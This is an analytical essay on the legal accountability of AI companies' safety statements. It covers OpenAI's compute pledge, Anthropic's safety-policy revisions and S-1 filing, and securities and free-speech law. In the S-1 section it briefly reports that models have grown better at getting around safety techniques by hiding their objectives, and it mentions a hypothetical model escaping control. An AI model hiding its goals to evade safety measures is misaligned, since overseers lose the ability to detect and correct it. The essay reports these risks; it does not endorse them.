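OpenAI described the pledge in two ways in the same announcement. It opened by saying it was starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort", which most readers would take as a promise to that team. Further down, it dedicated the computing power "over the next four years" to the problem of controlling superintelligent AI and said it expected many teams to contribute, which reads more like a promise to a field of research. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote on Twitter at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent'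 AI* (2023). That phrase omits the limit to computing power secured by July 2023.

Kahn's anonymous sources said the team never received a separate allocation of computing power. They said it drew on the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI revised every quarter, and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budgets. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. In May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned, OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

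One source told Kahn that OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20%. The source gave three possible readings, which would have required very different amounts in the first year.

| Reading | Due in the first year, as a share of computing power secured by July 2023 | Did OpenAI fall short, if the sources are right? |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in each of four years | 20% | Yes, if the promise was to the team |
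| 5% a year for four years | 5% | Unclear, since the sources said only that the team got nowhere near 20% |
| Very little at first, with most in the fourth year | 1% or 2% | Possibly not |

The "1% or 2%" in Kahn's article is therefore part of a hypothetical schedule. It doesn't measure what the team received, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published that figure.

On the third and most generous reading, OpenAI still has until July 2027 to keep its promise, which might be easy by then. If the company's computing power has grown tenfold since July 2023, a fifth of the original amount is only 2% of what it has now. But this reading is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the announcement. OpenAI wanted to solve the problem within four years, so withholding most of the computing power until the last year would make little sense.

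Even if OpenAI broke the promise, a plaintiff alleging that the announcement was fraudulent would have to prove that in July 2023 the company didn't intend to keep it. Kahn's sources disagree about when the team's problems getting computing power started. Five of them said that the problems got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other directors tried and failed to remove Altman. That suggests that the promise was sincere but lost its strongest defender inside the company. But another source said that the problems began as soon as the team did, which is more consistent with a promise that management never planned to keep.

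The lack of a formula also helps the plaintiff, because a company that means to set aside a fifth of its chips would normally work out how many chips that is. OpenAI could answer that Leike and Sutskever wrote the announcement themselves and evidently believed it. The plaintiff would reply that only the intentions of the people who controlled the budget matter. Budget papers and messages from the summer of 2023 would probably settle the question, but outsiders don't have them.

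The plaintiff would also have to show that the promise mattered to the people whom the relevant law protects. Few customers are likely to have subscribed to ChatGPT because of it. Researchers who joined the team have a more natural complaint, since the announcement invited them to apply and they couldn't do ambitious experiments without chips. California's Labor Code prohibits employers from persuading people to move for work by knowingly misrepresenting the kind or character of the job. A researcher who moved to San Francisco to join the team might argue that its computing power was part of the job's character, but would still have to prove that OpenAI knew the promise was false. Fraud claims in California generally expire three years after the plaintiff discovered the facts, or should have discovered them. For many people, Kahn's article of May 2024 may have started that period, in which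 case their claims would expire in May 2027.

OpenAI's later statements may be easier to challenge than the original pledge. On August 1, 2024, more than two months after the company disbanded the team, Altman posted that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of "the computing resources" to safety work across the whole company, as it had said the previous July (NDTV, 2024). The post makes one claim about OpenAI's current policy and another about its earlier statement. The second claim is inaccurate on an ordinary reading, because the 2023 announcement dedicated the computing power to controlling superintelligence and described the team's work as additional to existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. If OpenAI counted that existing work towards the 20%, it was keeping a different, easier promise.

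Altman also didn't mention that the pledge covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Many readers would have understood him to mean a fifth of everything the company had in 2024. A plaintiff could check that reading against OpenAI's computing budget for that summer. If OpenAI was using far less than a fifth for safety, Altman's post was false when he wrote it, unless the company planned to use more over the following three years, in which case the post was merely imprecise.

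### Anthropic's revisions of its safety framework

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, the company wrote that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures, according to PC Gamer. Anthropic openly dropped this commitment, its most famous, in version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026.

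Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in a post on the same day. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Governments had acted more slowly than the company had hoped. It also expected that it might not be able to build some of the strongest safeguards alone, and cited a report by the research organisation RAND that described the highest level of security against theft as "currently not possible". Firstpost reported that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

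Thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke a promise by withdrawing its commitment to pause, and that some now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless. Anthropic's best answer is that it withdrew the commitment before the conditions for a pause had arisen. It had always called the policy a living document, so it had arguably promised to pause only while the policy required it.

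There is also evidence that the company meant what it wrote. To comply with the framework, it built filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons and began using them in May 2025. According to Anthropic's (2026) log of changes, it had reported its own lapses in October 2024, including a set of tests that was three days late and some tests that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. A company that never intended to follow its framework would have had little reason to check for lapses. A claim of promissory fraud would therefore be weak.

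A claim that the commitment was misleading while it lasted would be stronger. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that a footnote in the framework contained an escape clause. At first the clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of its danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Yet many people thought the pause commitment was binding, and Williams and Freund say the company failed to correct them. The footnote might not excuse the company, but a regulator would have to show that the misunderstanding affected customers' decisions.

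The revision itself is less troubling legally than Gateway Learning's, because Anthropic applied it to future models and customers who disliked it could leave. The greater concern is safety, because a promise to pause is easy to keep until a company has a dangerous model and a competitor close behind, and nobody can rely on a promise that the company can withdraw at that point. Smaller revisions raise the same concern. On May 14, 2025, the same month it activated its stronger protections, Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, and called the change a minor revision.

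Williams and Freund nevertheless prefer the open revision to the alternatives. If Anthropic had kept the commitment and relied on the escape clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that its own models added little risk, even if they added a lot. Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first, but they concluded that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company wouldn't follow. That conclusion seems right as far as truthfulness is concerned, since someone reading the new version is less likely to be misled about what Anthropic will do. But the revision doesn't help people who supported or joined the company because of the old version.

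Anthropic also replaced some promises with public goals that it grades itself on, "rather than being hard commitments". It is almost impossible to call a missed goal a false statement, but a claim to have met one is a statement of fact. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reported that the company had completed a goal almost three months early. The goal was to build an internal method that found ways around its weapons filters at least as well as the outsiders it pays to do so, and the company compared the two. If the comparison had never taken place, the announcement would be false, even though the goal wasn't binding.

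SB 53's duty to comply with a published framework may not cover Anthropic's better-known safety policy, because the company has a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, for meeting its statutory obligations. If a court held that only this document binds Anthropic, the company could break a promise in the better-known policy without violating that duty. A false claim about either document could still violate the law's clause on catastrophic risk.

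On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This was a statement of present fact, and a general release the following week would have contradicted it. The pause was also narrower than the old commitment, which covered training. Anthropic doesn't seem to have restored that commitment, since its policy page still listed the July version of the framework as the latest on December 2 (Anthropic, 2026). The company can therefore end the pause whenever it likes without breaking a promise, unless it made one elsewhere.

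### How often companies keep their commitments

The most systematic evidence comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which covers the sixteen companies that had signed by July 2024. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to look for weaknesses. Two of them scored each company independently, using only what it had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest.

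Companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored 13%. The averages for each commitment varied just as widely.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Label or trace AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on capabilities, limits and risks | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
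| Share safety information with companies and governments | 53% |
| Attack their own models to find weaknesses | 35% |
| Use AI to address society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 17% or 23% |

The last row has two figures because Wang and colleagues scored Palantir at zero in one part of the paper and at 100% in another.

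A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, so these scores don't show that companies broke 47% of their promises. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company might protect its model weights very well but prefer not to explain how. The scores can also be too generous. Half of the companies made no audio or image models, so they could get full marks for labelling without doing anything. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The study also can't show whether the commitments changed companies' behaviour, since they may have planned to do many of these things anyway.

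OpenAI's score illustrates another limit. The company came first for a period that includes the months when its Superalignment team was reportedly short of chips. It got the point for advancing safety research because the White House commitments didn't specify how much research a company had to do. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify a goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. This would help courts as well as researchers, because a judge must decide what a promise to "protect children" required before finding that a company broke it.

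One commitment that sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 is easier to check. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. METR's comparison of the twelve frameworks that existed by December 2025 includes ten of those companies, which suggests that the other six, including IBM, Samsung and Mistral, still hadn't published one ten months after the deadline. The count doesn't show whether the ten followed their frameworks.

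### Statement C: "We will give a fifth of our computing power to safety research"

The imaginary company's chief executive made statement C in an interview in March. Suppose by December the company is giving safety research 4% of its computing power.

If the chief executive had told the finance director the day before the interview that the figure was "just for the podcast", the promise would have been false when it was made, and that message would be strong evidence of promissory fraud. Regulators could treat the statement as deceptive if it also mattered to customers. The statement might also violate SB 53 if listeners would understand the research to be part of how the company manages catastrophic risk. The good-faith exception wouldn't apply.

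Suppose instead that the board had approved the plan in February and engineers had reserved the chips. In August a competitor released a better model, and the company took back most of the chips to train its own. The promise in the March interview was sincere, so it wasn't a lie. People could fairly criticise the company for breaking it, but US law would probably give them no remedy. If the chief executive repeated the promise in October, however, that statement would be false.

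The hardest case is a chief executive who meant the promise but hadn't asked anyone whether it was possible to keep. This isn't fraud in California. The FTC could argue that the statement was misleading because such a precise figure implied a plan and there was none. SB 53's good-faith exception probably wouldn't apply, because it was unreasonable not to check when that would have taken one phone call.

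All of these outcomes depend on everyone agreeing on what the promise meant. The chief executive didn't give a starting date, define safety research or say whether the fifth would grow with the company. A lawyer could use each gap to argue that the company had kept its word. A more useful promise would be: "From July until the end of next year, one in five of our chips will be reserved for the safety team, and we'll publish the figures every quarter." The company would find it much harder to claim later that it had meant something else.

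### Statement D: "Safety is our first priority"

Statement D, which the same chief executive posted on social media, is probably puffery. Nobody can measure a priority directly, few customers would choose a chatbot because its maker claimed to have this one, and companies with dangerous products often say similar things.

Context can change this. Suppose a journalist asked whether the company skipped a safety test to meet its launch date, and the chief executive replied only, "Safety is our first priority." Many readers would take that as a denial. If the company had skipped the test, a regulator could challenge that implied denial.

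A claim to be safer than competitors can also be treated as a statement of fact. In 2015 taxi companies sued Uber over its claims to offer the safest rides on the road. A federal judge in California refused to dismiss those claims as puffery, because customers might believe that an Uber was measurably safer than a taxi. An AI company that advertised its model as "the safest you can buy" would run a similar risk.

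The right outcome is less clear if the company's own documents contradict the slogan. If the chief executive had instructed in writing that launch dates take precedence over safety reviews, Statement D would be untrue in a fairly plain sense, and the instruction would prove that the chief executive knew it. But a secret instruction wouldn't change how the public reads the slogan, so reasonable people still wouldn't rely on it. The Florida Attorney General's suit may test this point, because it challenges OpenAI's similar claim that safety is core to its mission. A regulator would have a better chance of winning a case over a more specific statement, such as "We have never put a launch date ahead of a safety review."

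## What securities law already demands of executives

A developer's promise to give a fifth of its computing power to safety research would lead few customers to choose its chatbot, but it might matter much more to investors, because computing power is one of an AI company's largest costs. According to Rijo (2026), Anthropic went from a profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to an operating loss of $567 million in the third after spending $5 billion on short-term computing power (*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

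Investors who lose money because of an executive's false statement may be able to sue the executive, even if the statement came in an interview or a social media post. Securities law is therefore the closest existing model for a rule on what executives say about AI safety.

### What Rule 10b-5 requires

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates US securities markets. Its Rule 10b-5, published in eCFR's *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices*, applies to "any person", so it covers a chief executive as well as a company. It prohibits untrue statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling a security. It also prohibits half-truths, which mislead listeners by leaving out a fact they need. The rule covers statements in any medium, not only advertisements.

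In August 2018, Elon Musk posted on Twitter that he was considering taking Tesla private and had "funding secured". The SEC sued him over the post. Musk and Tesla settled for $20 million each, and Musk stepped down as chairman. Investors also sued, but a jury found in 2023 that Musk wasn't liable. The judge had told jurors to treat the post as untrue, but investors must prove more than a false statement to win.

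| Element | Must the SEC prove it? | Must an investor prove it? |
|---|---|---|
| A false or misleading statement of material fact | Yes | Yes |
| Knowledge or recklessness | Yes | Yes |
| A connection with buying or selling securities | Yes | Yes |
| Reliance on the statement | No | Yes |
| A financial loss that the falsehood caused | No | Yes |

A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it significantly changed the overall picture. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024) that silence alone doesn't violate SEC Rule 10b-5(b), so an executive who never mentions a model's dangers hasn't broken that rule.

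Recklessness means an extreme departure from ordinary care, such as ignoring a danger so obvious that any reasonable person would have known of it. An executive who is merely careless doesn't violate Rule 10b-5, so the rule protects speakers more than the FTC Act and SB 53 do. Investors must also describe in their complaint specific facts that strongly suggest knowledge or recklessness, usually before they can demand the company's documents.

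Investors would struggle to prove reliance if each had to show that they had heard a particular podcast. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court let investors in widely traded shares establish reliance without showing this. The market price normally reflects what a company has said in public, so courts presume that anyone who bought at that price relied on those statements. To prove a loss, investors usually point to a fall in the share price when the truth came out.

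### Opinions and predictions

Executives often describe safety in terms of what they believe. The leading case on such statements is *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, told investors that it believed its contracts with drug companies were legal. The government later sued it over alleged kickbacks. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can still create liability in three situations:

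- the speaker doesn't actually hold it;
- it contains a factual claim that is untrue;
- it leaves out facts about its basis, so that a reasonable investor would be misled about how the speaker reached it.

In *Omnicare*, the Supreme Court explained that a company could mislead investors by saying it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. By the same reasoning, a chief executive who says "We believe our model can't help a novice make a biological weapon" could mislead investors if nobody had tested the model. *Omnicare* concerned a document for selling shares, but most federal appeals courts also apply its reasoning under Rule 10b-5.

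Predictions have more protection. In 1995 Congress created a safe harbour for forward-looking statements, which include forecasts and management's plans. An investor can't win a suit over such a statement if the speaker accompanied it with meaningful warnings about what might go wrong. Even without warnings, the investor must prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false. Statement C, "We will give a fifth of our computing power to safety research", describes a plan, so it would probably qualify, but a claim that the company already gives a fifth wouldn't. The safe harbour doesn't limit what the SEC can do.

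The U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements* has two important exclusions. The safe harbor applies only if the company is already subject to the SEC's reporting requirements, which most private companies aren't. It also doesn't cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Rose, a law professor, told the SEC that this second exclusion harms investors by leading companies to withhold nearly all of their public forecasts during an IPO.

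Speakers outside the safe harbour can still use "bespeaks caution", an older, judge-made defence that protects forecasts given with adequate warnings. Private companies can use it too, as Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) explains.

### Officer certification

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must personally certify that they have reviewed each quarterly and annual report and that, as far as they know, it contains no material falsehood. They also take responsibility for the company's disclosure controls, the procedures that bring important information to senior managers in time to disclose it. An officer who knowingly makes a false certification can face up to 10 years in prison, or 20 if the violation is wilful.

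The certification doesn't cover interviews, but a chief executive who has certified that important information reaches senior managers will find it harder to claim ignorance later, for example of a failed safety test. Some proposals for AI law would require a similar certification.

### *Shamoon v. GM*

A decision about self-driving cars is the most useful one for AI companies because the judge examined several kinds of safety claim and considered separately what each executive knew. General Motors (GM) owned most of Cruise, a driverless taxi company worth about $30 billion in February 2021. On October 2, 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car in San Francisco. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then drove on for about 20 feet with her underneath. GM's investors sued, alleging that executives had misled them about the technology and the accident.

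In March 2025, Judge Shalina Kumar decided which of the investors' claims could proceed in *In re: General Motors Company Securities Litigation* (opinion on FindLaw). At that stage she had to assume their allegations were true, so she didn't decide whether anyone had committed fraud.

| Statement | Did the investors adequately allege that it was false or misleading? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The cars were "fully driverless" | No; investors would have understood that there was no safety driver in the car | Dismissed |
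| The cars ran with "the human out of the loop" | Yes; investors could have understood that humans gave no input at all | Dismissed, because nothing showed that the speaker knew otherwise |
| The cars had "Level 4" autonomy | Yes; they allegedly failed to meet a technical standard | Allowed against Cruise and two of its executives |
| The cars were "safer than a human driver" | No; the investors gave no comparable figures for human drivers | Dismissed |
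| After hitting the pedestrian, the car came to a complete stop | Yes; Cruise left out the dragging | Allowed against Cruise and its chief executive |

"Level 4" is defined in a scale published by an engineering society, though "fully driverless" may sound like the bolder claim. A Level 4 car must do all the driving itself in the conditions it was designed for. If it can't continue a journey reliably, it must bring itself to a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. According to the investors, Cruise's cars often stalled in traffic, blocked emergency vehicles and had to be fetched by staff, and remote workers directed them 2% to 4% of the time. If so, the cars failed both requirements.

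The same facts didn't contradict the term "fully driverless". Cruise and GM had repeatedly explained that it meant having no driver in the car, which was true even if Cruise employed 1.5 support workers for every car. Cruise had also disclosed its use of remote workers.

The judge found that the phrase "the human out of the loop" could be false, but she dismissed the claim about it because the investors hadn't shown that the speaker, Cruise's then chief executive Daniel Ammann, received the data on remote workers. Alston & Bird (2025), a law firm, mistakenly describes her as refusing to dismiss the claim.

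Several other claims also depended on what each executive knew. Kyle Vogt, who succeeded Ammann, allegedly got a call about broken-down cars almost every night. He and the chief operating officer, Wayne West, also received monthly reports on how often remote workers stepped in. Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, chaired Cruise's board and saw quarterly updates, but nothing showed that she had learned the specific facts that contradicted "Level 4". The judge therefore let the Level 4 claims proceed against Vogt and West but not Barra.

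This gives executives some incentive not to ask for bad news. SB 53 partly counteracts that incentive by requiring quarterly reports to officers and directors, and Cooley notes that Connecticut has enacted a similar duty. If a chief executive received such a report in June and denied the problem in July, investors would have the kind of evidence they had against Vogt but not against Barra.

### Reports to regulators as evidence

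Nobody disputed that Cruise's statements about the accident were misleading. To show what Vogt knew, the judge relied mainly on an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which found that he had insisted on approving every video and media statement. After learning about the dragging, he and other executives decided to keep leaving it out. Cooley argues that the judge judged Cruise's public statements against its reports to regulators and found that the gaps between them supported the investors' case, but this overstates the role of those reports.

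The regulators' records still helped the investors. Cruise had told some regulators the truth but kept the full video from others, and it told the public only after California suspended its permit on October 24. The judge saw no legitimate reason for this. Cooley's broader prediction also seems right, because a confidential incident report would show what a company knew when it filed. If an executive said something different on a podcast a week later, investors who obtained the report could compare the two.

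The judge's ruling on the link to trading matters most for interviews. Cruise argued that it had been talking to journalists about an accident, not to investors about GM's shares. The judge held the link sufficient because major news outlets carried the statements and analysts would have considered them when valuing GM. By this reasoning, an AI executive who falsely tells a journalist that an escaped model did no damage could be liable to investors, even without mentioning the company's shares.

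In February 2026 the judge dismissed the remaining claims against GM and its officers because the investors had conceded that each defendant was responsible only for its own statements, according to *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026) by Paul, Weiss, which represented GM. The suit continued over Cruise, and in May the investors asked to proceed as a class, according to Law360's *Shamoon, et al v. General Motors Company et al*.

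For AI developers, the nearest equivalents to "Level 4" are the risk levels they define in their safety frameworks. A court could test the claim "This model is below our high-risk threshold for cyberattacks" against the framework, but "This model is well controlled" is much harder to test. Cooley therefore advises companies to use plain, nontechnical language and to check for words such as "all", "every" and "fully". This is sensible advice for avoiding lawsuits, but if executives follow it, the public will learn less from what they say.

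### AI washing cases and class actions

The SEC has brought its own AI washing cases. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle such claims. In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which sold a voice-ordering system to drive-through restaurants. Presto had said its AI eliminated the need for human order-takers, but people had to help with the vast majority of orders.

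Executives accused of misleading investors about AI can personally face criminal charges as well as civil suits. According to Alto Litigation's *AI Washing Revisited*, prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the former chief executive of the shopping app Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud in April 2025, and the SEC filed a parallel civil suit. He had allegedly raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when contractors in the Philippines and Romania sometimes did so by hand.

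Private suits are more common. Cooley reports that Cornerstone Research, a consultancy, counted 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025. That was 7% more than in 2024 and more than twice as many as in 2023, but a small share of the roughly 200 securities class actions that investors file each year.

Presto and Nate, like Cruise, allegedly concealed how much work people were doing. Investors care about this because human labour is expensive and limits how fast a company can grow. None of these SEC cases concerned a claim about catastrophic risk.

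### What Anthropic's listing changes

Anthropic first filed its registration statement, the document that describes a business to potential shareholders, on October 26, 2026. It revised the document on November 17 with *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its shares began trading on November 19, after it sold 980 million of them at $83 each, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026).

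The strictest rules apply to the registration statement. If it contains a material falsehood, people who bought shares in the offering can sue without proving that anyone knew about the falsehood or was reckless. The company has almost no defence, and directors and the officers who signed can avoid liability only by showing that they investigated properly and reasonably believed the document was true.

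An interview can become part of a company's registration statement. In 2004, Playboy published an interview with Google's founders days before the company's IPO, when the law restricted what they could say outside the official filings. Google responded by adding the interview to its registration statement.

Anthropic's filing is unusually frank for a sales document. The company warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). It also says that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline. If an Anthropic executive told an interviewer, "We can always tell what our models are trying to do," investors could use the filing to show that the company knew better.

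Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly in the filing and considerably plays down the danger. The State of AI describes the dilemma such a company faces. Using the same language as its most worried researchers gives hostile lawyers a written admission, but if it uses milder language, its own staff may contradict it in public.

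Amodei has been blunter elsewhere, putting the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, Nolan reports. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that in September he warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents that could take over the internet. Executives at Cruise allegedly reassured the public about problems they knew of internally, whereas Amodei's public warnings make it harder for investors to claim that Anthropic hid the danger from them.

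General warnings don't excuse a company for hiding something that has already happened. Facebook told investors that people might misuse its users' data when it allegedly knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already done so. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue over this. An AI developer would be open to the same kind of suit if one of its models had escaped its control without the public knowing and it then warned that this "could" happen.

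Anthropic would also find it hard to argue that its investors don't care about safety. It describes its public purpose on the first page of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026), it also warned investors that its views on safety could cause a political backlash. Because the founders jointly control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, other shareholders who dislike the company's safety policy can't easily change it. They can only decide whether to hold the shares, and they depend on accurate information to do that.

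The listing changes the legal risk of interviews in three main ways. Courts can now presume that investors relied on the market price, which makes a class action over a podcast remark practical. Amodei and the chief financial officer must certify the company's regular reports. In the executives' favour, the safe harbour should now protect forecasts they make after the offering.

Eleven days after trading began, Amodei announced Anthropic's pause in releases. A pause could reduce the company's revenue, so the announcement was probably material to investors. Nothing suggests that it was false, but if Amodei had known it was false, investors who sold shares because of it might have had a claim.

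### Companies that are still private

Rule 10b-5 also applies to private companies, because their shares are securities too. A well-known example is Theranos, a blood-testing company that never went public. In 2018 the SEC alleged that its chief executive, Elizabeth Holmes, had deceived investors, partly through media articles. She settled that case with a $500,000 penalty, and a jury later convicted her of defrauding investors.

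Investors in private companies, however, have a harder time suing over an interview. Their shares usually have no public market price that reflects what the company has said, so each investor must prove that they knew about the statement and relied on it. Someone who invested in OpenAI in late 2023 would have to show that its July promise of computing power influenced their decision. A large investor that asked about the promise during negotiations might have emails to prove this, but an employee who bought shares probably wouldn't.

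Private companies also don't have to file the regular reports that officers certify. Outsiders therefore have fewer documents to check an executive's remarks against, though SB 53 and similar laws require some.

### Falsehoods that don't cost investors money

Securities law protects people who trade securities. In *Blue Chip Stamps v. Manor Drug Stores* (1975), the Supreme Court held that only those who bought or sold securities can sue for damages under Rule 10b-5. If a chief executive falsely says that outside experts test every model, a person has no claim merely because they live near the laboratory or supported a weaker law after believing the statement. The SEC can act without proving a loss, but it must still show that the falsehood would have mattered to investors.

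Investors' interests can also conflict with the public's. Suppose a listed company's chief executive says the company gives a fifth of its computing power to safety research, when the real figure is 4%. If the truth comes out, the share price might rise, because investors learn that the company has more chips for its products than they thought. People who bought shares after the false claim would gain from the correction, and only those who sold between the claim and the correction could say the lie had cost them money.

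Securities suits may also come too late. A false claim that a model can't help anyone build a biological weapon might not affect the share price for years. If someone then used the model in an attack, the price would probably collapse and investors would sue. The victims of the attack would have to rely on other laws, and any damages the company paid to its shareholders would leave less money for the victims.

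In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) proposes that AI companies publish a second prospectus about the risks to people other than investors. SB 53 already requires developers to publish similar documents about catastrophic risk, but no executive has to certify them personally.

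## How far free speech law allows such rules

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech against Congress and the states, and it protects some false statements. The strength of that protection depends mainly on whether the speech is commercial. A state can ban a misleading advertisement for a chatbot. If an executive makes the same false claim while arguing about AI policy, the state may have to show that punishing it is necessary to prevent serious harm. A dispute over what an executive said about safety would therefore probably begin with whether the statement was commercial.

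### Two standards for false statements

Commercial speech, at its core, is speech that proposes a sale. Under the test from *Central Hudson* (1980), the First Amendment doesn't protect commercial speech that is misleading or promotes something illegal. The government can regulate truthful commercial speech only if it has a substantial reason and the rule directly serves that reason without restricting much more speech than necessary. If an advertisement is only potentially misleading, a state can't ban it completely when a disclaimer or other milder remedy would solve the problem.

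Other speech has much stronger protection. A law that restricts it because of its content must normally pass strict scrutiny, which few laws do. The government has to show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means.

In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects even some deliberate lies. Xavier Alvarez, a board member of a California water district, falsely told a public meeting that he had received the Medal of Honor, the highest US military decoration. The Stolen Valor Act made his lie a crime. The Court struck down the Act, six to three. Four of the six justices wrote that falsity alone doesn't remove protection, and that the government could have answered such lies by publishing a list of recipients. The other two applied a less demanding test. They noted that laws against lying usually require proof that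 the lie harmed someone, or apply only where harm is especially likely.

All six justices accepted that the government can punish fraud, defamation and perjury. Congress then passed a narrower law against lying about a medal to get money, property or another tangible benefit.

Federal appeals courts have since applied *Alvarez* to politics. In 2014 and 2016 they struck down Minnesota and Ohio laws against false campaign statements, although both laws covered only speakers who knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth.

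Those decisions could threaten the catastrophic risk clause in California's SB 53 if a court treated the speech as political. The clause covers misleading as well as false statements, a developer can violate it through carelessness, and the developer may have to prove its own good faith. A court might refuse to penalize a developer without proof of a deliberate lie, and perhaps even with it. California would still have better arguments than Minnesota and Ohio had, though it wouldn't need them if the statement were commercial. SB 53 covers only a few companies, which know facts about their models that outsiders can't check. A false assurance about a model that could help kill more than 50 people could also do more damage than a false campaign leaflet.

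### *Kasky v. Nike*

The lawsuit over Nike's statements about its suppliers' factories is the leading case on how to classify a company's public defence of itself. From October 1996, television and newspaper reports accused Nike's suppliers in Asia of paying workers less than the minimum wage, forcing them to work illegal overtime, abusing them and exposing them to toxic chemicals. In the press releases and letters that led to the suit, Nike claimed that workers earned on average double the local minimum wage, received free meals and health care, and worked in conditions that met local safety laws. It also bought full-page newspaper advertisements to publicise a report it had commissioned from Andrew Young, a former US ambassador, who found no evidence of illegal or unsafe conditions.

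Marc Kasky sued Nike and five of its officers and directors, including its co-founder Philip Knight, under California's Unfair Competition Law and False Advertising Law. He didn't claim that Nike had harmed him, because state law at the time let anyone sue on behalf of the public. Two lower courts ruled against him on the grounds that Nike had been taking part in a public debate.

The California Supreme Court disagreed by four votes to three. Justice Kennard (2002), in *Kasky v. Nike, Inc*, wrote for the majority that a court should consider three elements when it decides whether laws against commercial deception can apply to a statement:

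- the speaker, who is usually someone engaged in commerce or acting for someone who is;
- the intended audience, which is usually actual or potential customers, or people such as reporters who are likely to repeat the message to them or influence them;
- the content, which must be factual claims about the speaker's own products or business operations, made to promote sales.

Nike met all three. It sold shoes, and it sent one of its letters to university athletic directors, whose departments bought its products. Its press releases and letters to newspapers were addressed to the general public, but Kasky alleged that Nike also meant them to influence shoppers. In one letter to an editor, Nike's director of communications encouraged people to remember "during the shopping season" that the company led its industry in improving factory conditions. The claims about wages and safety concerned Nike's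 own operations, so it was in a good position to check them.

Kennard took the reasons for this test from earlier US Supreme Court decisions. A seller can verify facts about its own business more easily than a journalist can verify the news. It also has a financial reason to keep talking, so a penalty for false claims is less likely to silence it. And governments have long had the power to protect buyers. The majority held that commercial speech can include claims about more than a product's price or quality. A shop's advertisement that union workers picked its cherries qualifies, because some customers will buy the cherries for that reason.

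It made no difference that Nike was answering its critics. The majority cited a 1977 case in which a federal appeals court allowed the FTC to act against a trade association's false claims that no scientific evidence linked eggs to heart disease. The association had been responding to what the FTC called "anti-cholesterol attacks on eggs". Nike's opinions on globalisation, or on how much responsibility companies should take for foreign factories, kept full protection even when they appeared in the same letter as claims about wages.

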